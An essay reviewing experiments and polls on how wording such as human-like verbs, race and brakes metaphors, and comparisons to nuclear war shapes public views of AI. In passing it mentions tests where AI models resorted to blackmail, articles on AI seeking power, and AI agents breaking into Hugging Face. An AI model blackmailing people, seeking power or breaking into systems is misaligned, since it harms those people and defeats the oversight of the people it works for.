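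However, Brugman and colleagues included some experiments that changed more than words. They distinguish metaphorical words, such as "neck and neck" for two candidates, from metaphorical concepts. A newspaper uses the concept of a race when it reports mainly on who is ahead in the polls, even if the article uses no racing vocabulary. The concepts had larger effects than the words. But an article about polls gives readers different information from one about the candidates' tax plans, and its effect could come from that information. The smaller effect of words is a better guide to what a change of wording can do.

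Even that could be an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect. Brugman and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by including dissertations and conference papers, but they couldn't include experiments that nobody wrote up.

Researchers may also have tested rather mild metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviews 109 studies and compares experiments with research that analyses political language. The metaphors in the language research were typically more negative and extreme than those in the experiments. A speech that calls immigrants a flood may well affect opinions more than a paragraph that calls crime a beast. The average effect found in experiments could therefore understate the effect of the metaphors that worry people most.

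An average effect across many political topics can't show the effect for AI. Steen and colleagues mention the idea that people rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand a subject. Most people already know what crime is, but few know how a language model works, so metaphors might matter more for AI than for crime.

### Does it matter if a text says that AI "thinks"?

Critics have long argued that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", for instance, may suggest that the chatbot perceives things. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and colleagues at New York University and Boston University, tests whether such language changes people's opinions.

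Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, seeking people with no background in computer science. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. Participants also took a short test after each article, and the researchers kept only the 815 people who got at least seven of the nine test questions right.

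Four of the five groups read neutral explanations that the researchers had adapted from published articles. Two groups read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and two read about recommendation systems, which companies like Netflix use to suggest what to watch. For each technology, one group read a version that described the system in human-like terms, and the other read a plain version. The human-like article on language models says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain one has "the mechanisms behind them".

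The researchers made a text's description of AI less human-like in two ways. They replaced verbs associated with human activity, so that AI "produces" content instead of "crafting" it. They also described AI as something people use, not something that acts by itself. For example, they changed a statement that recommendation systems strongly influence what you buy to one that companies use these systems to influence what you buy.

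To measure the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues calculated how much each group's answers had changed and then compared the changes:

effect = (after − before) in the human-like group − (after − before) in the plain group

If agreement that people could lose control of AI rises by 0.3 points in the human-like group and 0.2 in the plain group, the effect of the wording is 0.1 points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as having just spent half an hour thinking about AI. This matters because some questions differed before and after reading, and the later ones might have been easier to agree with.

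The researchers judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times as likely the results are under one hypothesis as under another. Here the two hypotheses are that the wording has an effect and that it has none. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. A factor near 1 means that the results are about equally likely under both hypotheses, so they give little evidence for either.

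The 13 outcomes included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will equal doctors and teachers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good or bad for society. When the results for both technologies were combined, they favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

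For the plain text about recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on how much readers blamed developers or the AI. The text repeatedly names companies as the ones doing the influencing, which might have been expected to shift blame from the AI to developers.

The results for language models alone are less clear. Seven outcomes favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the question about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect. One weak result among so many comparisons could easily be chance. But loss of control was one of the inconclusive outcomes. The evidence that human-like language doesn't affect fear of losing control therefore comes partly from texts about recommendation systems, such as Netflix's, which few people expect to escape human control. An experiment with more readers of the language-model texts would better test whether such language affects the fear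 that AI researchers discuss.

The difference between the two language-model texts may also have been weaker than it looks. Both groups appear to have taken the same reading test, and its possible answers included statements that a new model had "an in-depth reasoning process" and that its results were comparable to those of PhD students. If so, readers of the plain text also saw human comparisons.

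Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, once before reading and once after. The researchers had GPT-5.4 count the human-like phrases and checked its counts by hand. For language models, there was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that the two versions did not differ in their effect on these descriptions. One explanation is that people already talk about chatbots in human terms, so reading such terms again changes nothing. About 89% of the participants had used a chatbot.

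Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single reading session could miss the effect of long exposure to human-like language. They add that even a small effect could matter if it reaches many millions of people. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence that the effect exists.

### What about texts that warn of danger?

A null result is more convincing if the method can detect a real change. Hou and colleagues therefore gave a fifth group what they call the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper report about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

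After reading, this group had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were 147,324 for social impact and 37 for safety testing. These measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was.

This result is less certain than those numbers suggest. The group had only 97 people, and the researchers compared these people's later answers only with their earlier ones. The earlier and later questions about safety testing were different, and everyone answered them in the same order. An early question might have been about preventing harmful uses and a later one about something that sounds harder to test for, in which case confidence would fall whatever people had read. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between human-like and plain texts, because it would change both groups'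 answers equally, but this result has no second group for comparison.

The other four groups could serve as that second group, because they answered the same questions before and after reading neutral articles. If their confidence in testing fell by as much, the warnings can't have been the reason. Hou and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could make this comparison.

The result for social impact is stronger, because that question was the same both times. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky's criticism of before-and-after questions still applies. People who answer a question, read eight pages about disaster and then see the same question again may guess that their answer is supposed to change, and may change it to please the researcher who is paying them. The neutral groups couldn't fully control for this, because their articles didn't suggest which way an answer should change.

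The results on loss of control were inconclusive for the warning group, which is surprising because the articles they read described AI systems that drift away from their goals, seek power and blackmail executives. Perhaps 97 people were too few, or the change of questions hid a real shift. The articles may also have made people think worse of AI in general without convincing them that they couldn't turn it off. The group's answers about who is responsible for harm and about AI replacing workers probably didn't change much.

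Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance matters more than its style. That is plausible and fits what Steen and colleagues found about crime. But the warning articles differed from the neutral ones in both substance and style. They reported alarming experiments and quoted a famous scientist, and they also compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons and said the clock was ticking. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test a version with the same facts in calmer language.

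The warning group also used more human-like language in their own descriptions afterwards. The researchers call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they call a factor of 2.9 weak in the same passage, so the finding is best treated as tentative.

### Trust in AI products

An earlier experiment measured trust in products instead of opinions about AI in general. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 AI products in eight pairs, including two drones, two language tutors and two services that diagnose illness. They wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. The 954 participants saw every pair, with one product described in human-like language and the other in plain language, and chose which product they would trust more or which would give better results. The experiment randomized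 which product in each pair got the human-like description, so differences in the products' own appeal should even out.

There were four kinds of human-like language, in which a product might "know" or "believe" things, act on its own initiative, have "neurons" like a brain, or "tell" its users something. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. Some combinations of product and language seemed to matter more than human-like language in general. Age was the only participant characteristic associated with a preference for one style.

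When people explained their choices, they often mentioned what was at stake if the product failed, or said they had picked the lesser of two evils. This suggests that they were mostly judging the products rather than the wording. A patient choosing between two diagnostic apps may care a lot about what happens if the app is wrong and hardly notice whether it is described as "believing" or "calculating".

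The two experiments support each other, because they used different texts, questions and participants and both found little effect. Hou and colleagues also cite John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025), who tested whether calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" changed people's judgements and found no overall effect. But a forced choice between two products is a poor test of worry, because someone who fears that AI will end humanity still has to pick one of the two tutors.

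*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020), found that metaphors changed what people thought of a chatbot they used themselves. The experiment introduced the chatbot to 260 participants with metaphors that suggested different levels of warmth and competence. "Toddler", for example, suggests much less competence than "experienced butler". People who didn't know which metaphor had been used were secretly writing the chatbot's replies, so it performed equally well under every metaphor.

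Participants liked the chatbot better when the metaphor had suggested less competence. Someone who expects a toddler is pleasantly surprised by a sensible answer, while someone who expects a butler is quicker to notice mistakes. But in a separate study, people who had not yet tried the chatbot found it more attractive when the metaphor suggested more competence. So a metaphor that suggests high competence can raise people's opinion of a system before they use it and lower it afterwards.

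The later studies may have found so little effect partly because the human-like words they tested implied no particular level of performance. A recommendation system that "decides" what to show you could be excellent or terrible. Khadpe and colleagues' metaphors, by contrast, set expectations about how good the chatbot would be, which participants could immediately check.

### Does the name matter?

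Some critics object to the name "artificial intelligence" itself. In 2022, Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". One concern is that the public will assume the technology is more capable than it is. Inie and colleagues agree that the term is poorly defined and prefer "probabilistic automation". Their experiment doesn't show whether changing the name would matter, because it compared two styles of description, and some of the products had "AI" in their names, such as DermAI Scan.

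Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of names more directly in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they gave different names to a system that makes decisions about people. The name affected how complex the system seemed and how much people trusted it.

A name may have more effect than a verb because it tells people what kind of thing they are reading about. A job applicant who is told that "a computer program" will sort the applications may imagine a simple list of rules, but if she is told that "AI" will do it, she may imagine something like ChatGPT. Both guesses are reasonable, and her trust could differ because she is judging a different system in each case.

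The problem is worse with "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", because these terms refer to different things. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If a poll found more worry about "superintelligence" than about "AI", respondents might simply be right that a more powerful system is more dangerous.

To isolate the effect of the name, pollsters could give everyone the same description, such as "a computer system that can do most office work as well as a person", and randomly vary only the label. If people who saw "superintelligence" were still more worried than those who saw "AI", the name would be the cause. But some respondents would probably trust the label over the description, so pollsters would also have to ask what kind of system each person had in mind.

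## Do comparisons change how fast AI seems to be moving?

A name such as "superintelligence" may change what kind of system people imagine, while comparing AI progress to a race, a takeoff or an explosion implies something about its speed. Hearing these comparisons repeatedly might make people think AI is moving faster, but the best-known experiment on AI and race language didn't test this. Everyone in it read the words "arms race", and the questions were about policy. Most of the evidence on perceived pace is indirect and comes from research on how people misjudge growth and from surveys of what they expect and want.

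### Speed and control in metaphors for progress

Metaphors for AI progress differ in how fast they suggest AI is moving and in whether they suggest anyone can stop it. The table gives the most natural reading of each metaphor, though listeners may interpret them differently.

| Metaphor | Speed | Who is in control | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | As fast as possible, compared with a rival | Each runner, but only over their own speed | Run faster |
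| Takeoff | Slow at first, then suddenly fast | The pilot, until the plane is too fast to stop | Check everything early |
| Explosion | Almost instant | Nobody, once it starts | Prevent it or contain it |
| Wave | As fast as the sea brings it | Nobody | Prepare for it |
| Staircase | One step at a time, with places to stop | The climber | Test each step before the next |
| Brakes | Already moving, perhaps too fast | The driver | Slow down, or refuse to |

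Some comparisons are close to literal predictions. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", because each improved machine could design the next. How well that phrase describes AI depends on how much AI can speed up its own development, which is an engineering question.

AI researchers debate whether takeoff will be fast or slow, but even a "slow" takeoff may last only a few years, which the public might not expect. A speaker can also use a metaphor and reject the conclusion it invites. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. Although nobody can contain a real wave, he argued in the book that people must find a way to contain the technology.

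### Pacing, braking and winning in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that the world lacks such tools and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If developing AI is like driving a car, the employees were asking someone to install brakes. Politicians call the rivalry they describe a race.

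Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase that September. "Pace" is also a runner's word, but a runner who paces herself holds back so that she can finish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and that progress "will still seem fast". He also wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, presumably because he expected some readers to take "race" as a call for speed. The sequel then uses driving metaphors, describing "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and a need to slow down on the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

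Donald Trump used the same two images, a contest and brakes, to argue against slowing down. KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Two weeks later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, he says the contest with China will have a winner and a loser and no "second place". The image of brakes leaves more room for control than that of an explosion, because a driver can still choose to brake.

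House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress "just races in" to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". In the same sentence, he used "race" to mean both acting hastily and competing with another country. He apparently thought that the AI industry needed to move fast and that Congress would be wrong to rush.

"Pacing" can mean quite different policies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told CNBC that his company was pacing its progress, and that this sometimes meant not training a model at all. Someone else could use the word for an extra month of safety tests. A poll that found wide support for "pacing" would therefore not show how much slower people want AI to go.

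None of this shows what listeners conclude from the words. Amodei's first essay also makes the factual claim that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. A reader who finishes the essay thinking AI is moving quickly may have believed that claim and hardly noticed the metaphor.

### Why is steady doubling hard to picture?

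People find exponential growth, in which something multiplies by the same number in every period, especially hard to judge. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After two years, it will have doubled six times, to 64 hours. If the length instead grows by one hour every four months, it will reach only 7 hours.

The two forecasts are easy to confuse at first. Both give 2 hours after four months, and after eight months the first gives 4 hours and the second gives 3. After four years, the first gives 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and the second gives 13 hours.

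In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same rate of growth, it would be about 22,000. Nine in ten people gave less than half that. Researchers now call the tendency to underestimate this kind of growth exponential growth bias.

A later paper by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describes such answers with a simple model. People continue the growth at a constant rate, but that rate is much too low. If a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, people multiply it by roughly e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at each step, b is 0.693, so even someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply it by only e^0.139, which is growth of about 15% per step.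 In the invented example, she would expect the AI system to reach about 2.3 hours in two years, less than the 7 hours from adding an hour each time.

According to the paper, showing people a longer stretch of the series doesn't reduce the error. Inverting the numbers helps somewhat. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) gave people series that shrink instead of grow, much as a report on crowding might give the land per person instead of the number of people per square kilometre. Only about a quarter of those who saw the shrinking series extrapolated correctly.

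People also tend not to notice the mistake. In an experiment described in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overrated their accuracy even though they were paid for good estimates. The paper notes that a calculator can fix bad arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

Researchers tried correcting the bias during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people tended to think infections were growing in a straight line, and that correcting this significantly increased support for social distancing. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, likewise reports that short educational messages can reduce the bias and so increase approval of such measures.

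This suggests that changing how fast people think a danger is growing can change which policies they support. But the researchers used an explanation of growth, not a metaphor. Explaining the growth of AI would also be harder. Anyone can understand why infections double, since each infected person infects others, and everyone could see the case numbers. Few people have heard of a measure of AI task length, and no equally simple mechanism explains why it should keep doubling.

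### Why might the doubling stop?

A person who expects less than 22,000 in the pollution experiment may still understand the mathematics. Wagenaar and Sagaria's answer is correct only if the index keeps growing at the same rate, which means rising another 149-fold in five years. She may reasonably think that a government would step in or that the factories would run out of coal.

Most things that grow exponentially eventually reach a limit. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that a logistic model may therefore be more appropriate for the long run. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then levels off. The early part of the curve is a poor guide to when growth will slow, so a forecaster needs to know something about what causes the growth.

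AI developers have made much of their progress by using more chips, electricity and money, and they can't keep doubling these forever. Longer tasks may also be harder in ways that short ones don't reveal. A human assistant who can write a one-hour memo may not be able to run a three-month project, where she would have to notice that the client has changed his mind. If the invented example continued for six years, task length would reach about 262,000 hours, or 131 years of full-time work. Long before then, either the trend would break or the measure would stop meaning much.

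The doubling time could also become shorter if AI takes over more of the work of building AI, as Amodei says is happening. So someone who wants to correct the public's view of AI's pace has to teach people about exponents and also defend a forecast that informed people disagree about.

### Does the bias explain what people expect from AI?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that exponential growth bias makes warnings about AI less effective. Their example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. They say readers have no intuitive grasp of such growth, so the scenario feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. But the evidence they cite is about growth in general, not about how people extrapolate AI progress. Readers may also have dismissed the scenario because they disagreed with its assumptions.

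*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). One question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among the experts and 2028 among the superforecasters.

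The institute also asked how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The three groups' answers hardly differed. The two middle columns of the next table show when each group should expect eight-hour tasks, calculated by assuming that progress continues at the rate the group forecast for the rest of 2026.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, if growth is a straight line | Eight hours, if growth is exponential | Group's own median date |
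|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |

If the public had mistaken exponential growth for a straight line, its median date would be around 2029. The actual median is 2037, which implies that task length will grow by only about half an hour a year after 2026. The more severe underestimate in Wagenaar's model could produce a date that late, but so could other things. People may expect progress to slow down, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking that the answers fit together. "2037" may also just mean "in ten years or so". The experts' date is slightly later than a straight line would give too, and they presumably understand exponential growth. The two medians may not describe any one person's view, because the person with the median answer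 to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already too low when the survey closed. On 8 May METR, an organisation that tests AI models, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded that forecast.

A direct test of the bias would show people the past lengths of tasks and ask them to continue the series. Half would learn that the numbers describe AI, and half would see them without a label. If both groups underestimated the next values equally, the cause would be the difficulty of predicting exponential growth. If only the first group underestimated them, the cause would be that group's beliefs about AI.

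### Can AI be "too fast" and still far off?

About two-thirds of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast, and the public's median forecast is that AI won't be able to do an ordinary working day's worth of software work for more than a decade. The results come from different samples, so they don't show that the same people hold both views, though a person could hold both without contradiction.

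People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they want or think is safe, so they can say this without expecting rapid progress. Marlene, the invented bookkeeper, might not expect software to do a full day's work by itself until 2037 and still find AI too fast because her firm gave her a week to learn a new program.

When some AI developers call AI fast, they similarly mean that it is fast compared with the people who have to deal with it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to the Hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature. Treebeard needs a whole day to say hello to another tree, so the Hobbits can hardly get him to act in time. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that developers may have to pace AI so that society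 has time to "harden" around its new capabilities. If Congress took ten years to pass a law, AI could be too fast for it even at the speed the public forecasts.

People may also have different things in mind. The forecast was about software tasks in a test that most respondents had probably never heard of, while "developing too fast" may make people think of a bank's chatbot or a nearby data center. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,741 registered voters polled by Change Research in February expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Someone could expect that and still expect slow progress on hard tasks, because even today's AI could change a person's job a good deal once her employer starts using it.

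The public expects less from AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The public's average was 7.18 in the summer of 2025 and 7.25 the following spring. Over the same nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Americans heard a great deal about the AI race during those months, but the public's expectations barely moved. This is weak evidence that such talk has no large effect, since expectations might have fallen without it.

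The share of people who say AI is moving "too fast" is a poor measure of how fast people think it is moving. If an experiment found that race language raised that share, respondents might think AI is moving faster, or they might only have become less comfortable with the same speed. Asking what year they expect AI to reach a particular milestone would better separate these explanations.

### Experiments with the word "race"

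Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on AI and race language for a report published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of that report, describes what they did. Every respondent read that leading analysts believe an AI arms race is beginning between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into autonomous weapons, surveillance and other military systems. Some read nothing else. The others also read one of three short news articles:

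- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

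On average, Americans weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment in AI. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so people who wanted to cooperate were about as likely as anyone else to want more military AI. The articles made little difference, except for the one with Musk's warning, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the report.

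The article quoting Hawking had no similar effect, which is odd because it contained the same warning about war. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive on this subject, or Hawking's appeal to common humanity distracted people from the risk. The difference could also be due to chance, since three articles and two policies make six comparisons. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the word "race". All the groups read "arms race", so the phrase can't have caused the differences between them. The articles also differed in their arguments and in the people they quoted, so the experiment tested their content. It measured policy preferences, and a respondent might have favoured military investment because she thought AI was moving quickly, or because she distrusted China and had no opinion about AI's speed.

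People's views of a race also depend on who they believe is ahead. In another part of the same survey, 46% of Americans who were asked about the United States rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 52% of those asked about China said the same of China. A respondent who thinks her country is behind may take the word "race" as a reason to hurry. In 2026 Trump was telling Americans that they were leading "by a lot", and someone who believed him might relax on hearing the same word.

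A 2017 study about climate change comes closer to measuring perceived pace. The psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau had Americans read about efforts to reduce carbon emissions, described as either a war or a race against climate change. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk, and were more willing to change their own behaviour, than people who read about a race. So "race" may not be an especially alarming word, at least compared with "war".

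Applying this result to AI is risky. In a race against climate change, everyone shares a goal and moving faster reduces the danger sooner, but in the AI race, countries compete with each other and moving faster may increase the danger. Urgency is also different from pace, since a person can think a slow process needs attention today.

Researchers could test the effect of the word "race" by changing only that word to "work" in a passage about building advanced AI. They could then ask readers of each version what year they expect AI to be able to do particular things, such as a programmer's day of work, and ask separately whether that is too soon.

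Researchers could also tell some participants that experts expect advanced AI by 2030 and others that experts expect it by 2060. The first group should then give earlier dates because they have just read an earlier expert forecast, which is an effect of information rather than wording. Varying the forecast independently of the word "race" would show how the two effects compare in size. If the word moved expectations by two months and the forecast moved them by ten years, politicians' choice of metaphor would matter much less than the forecasts they repeat.

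### Do people who want to win also want to race?

Most Americans seem to accept one part of the race metaphor, that it matters who leads. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults in which 37% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 10 out of 10, and 72% rated it at least 6. Almost identical shares gave those ratings when asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

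RAND, a research institute, takes this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. The answers don't fully support that, because people rated leadership without having to give anything up for it. Most would probably also give a high rating to leading the world in medicine. Concern about China also didn't stop people from using Chinese software. RAND notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, it became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

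People who said they were more familiar with AI thought American leadership in it was more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many people want the United States to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, and that concern about China comes from feelings about China. That is plausible, but people rated their own familiarity, and the survey can't show cause and effect.

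*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a RAND study, asked 2,000 US adults which of six options they would trust most to oversee the most powerful AI systems. The options included the US government, a private company, a foreign government and no oversight. Respondents preferred multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business, which doesn't fit the comparison of AI development to a race. They had also rated US dominance as very important, but the two views are compatible, since people may want their country to win and still want shared oversight.

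Asking people to choose between safety and staying ahead is a harder test. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if this might mean giving up the lead to China. According to Swartz, a majority would. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

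Most of these voters chose regulation despite having heard politicians argue for years that it would make America lose the AI race. The argument may still have had an effect, because support for strict rules could have been higher without it. In the question, the American lead was also only "potentially" at stake, so voters could hope to have strict rules and keep the lead. The majority might well have been smaller if respondents had been told that China would certainly take the lead and had been asked to imagine Chinese AI in American hospitals and weapons.

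## Do comparisons and warnings change how much seems to be at stake?

The best-known comparison in the debate about AI risk is probably the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which ranked extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers put AI in the same class of danger without claiming that it works like a bomb or a virus, so the comparison is only about stakes.

Days later, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 US adults. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. The results were similar when the question was whether people supported or opposed it (58% and 22%). Yet 68% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

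The same survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. An estimated half of Americans would put it at 15% or more, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said zero. A minority gave very high numbers, which pulled the average up to 26%. Rethink Priorities had offered verbal answers instead in April, and an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely", though that survey asked about shorter periods. Many people evidently don't have a settled number in mind.

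Someone can therefore call extinction a global priority, put its chance at 1% and hardly ever worry about it. Studies of warnings often mix concern with two other outcomes, perceived stakes and willingness to act. Perceived stakes are how much good or harm a person thinks AI could do, which researchers usually measure by asking how likely or how bad a harm would be. Willingness to act is whether the person would do something about the harm, such as sign a petition. Suppose Marlene, the invented bookkeeper, reads an article about engineered viruses and raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 5%. Her perceived stakes have risen, but she was already "very concerned", so her reported concern can't rise much further, and she may still never write to her representative.

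### Was the comparison with nuclear war the obstacle?

To find out why people disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
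|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison. One called it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". But others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, so they might have disagreed even without the comparison.

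By a rough calculation, the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war lowered agreement by at most 11 percentage points. The 36% who cited other priorities were about 123 people, or 11% of everyone who took part, and the effect would be that large only if all of them would have agreed with a version that left the comparison out. The real figure is probably lower, and the comparison may also have won over people who would otherwise have taken "AI risk" to mean job losses. This estimate assumes that people know why they disagreed, but Rethink Priorities points out that they may have made up their minds first and found a reason afterwards.

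Someone can also reject the ranking and still think AI is very dangerous, partly because some readers take "alongside" to mean "as important as" and others take it to mean "somewhere on the same list". A person who thinks nuclear war is ten times worse than anything AI could do would reject the ranking on the first reading but could accept it on the second. Rethink Priorities concludes that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but that its data don't show whether this comparison made anybody less concerned about AI.

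Many people shared the objectors' ranking. In Rethink Priorities' survey that April, about ten times as many people chose nuclear war as chose AI for the most likely cause of human extinction, and twice as many chose a pandemic. An older survey in GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* asked Americans to rate the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. They gave weapons of mass destruction the highest average impact (3.04), compared with 2.69 for infectious disease and 2.29 for harmful consequences of AI. A failure to address climate change had about the same impact score as AI (2.25), but people thought it more likely. So a comparison with climate change might have met less resistance in 2019 than one with nuclear war, although "harmful consequences" covers much more than extinction.

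Climate change may also help explain why 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to disagree with the statement in the June survey, though most still agreed. Among people who explained their disagreement, 43% of the younger half and 28% of the older half cited other priorities. Rethink Priorities thinks the difference arises because young people care more about climate change and similar causes, but it found the difference while looking through the data, not by testing a prediction.

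The other common reasons were beliefs about what AI can do, unrelated to the comparison, so a better comparison would hardly have helped. One person had written a paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later. Another couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. Several thought a machine can only do what people program it to do. These answers are from 2023, and the person with the Siri problem might answer differently now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

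### Eleven arguments and 500 people

Arguments could raise the perceived stakes more than a one-sentence statement does. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal test of this. Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short texts, and then estimated the chance again. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

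In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and it suspects these caused the drop, because estimates rose overall once it removed them. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

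Even that small rise is uncertain. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, chance alone could have produced a gap of up to about 26 people. The actual gap was about 25, which suggests an effect but doesn't establish one.

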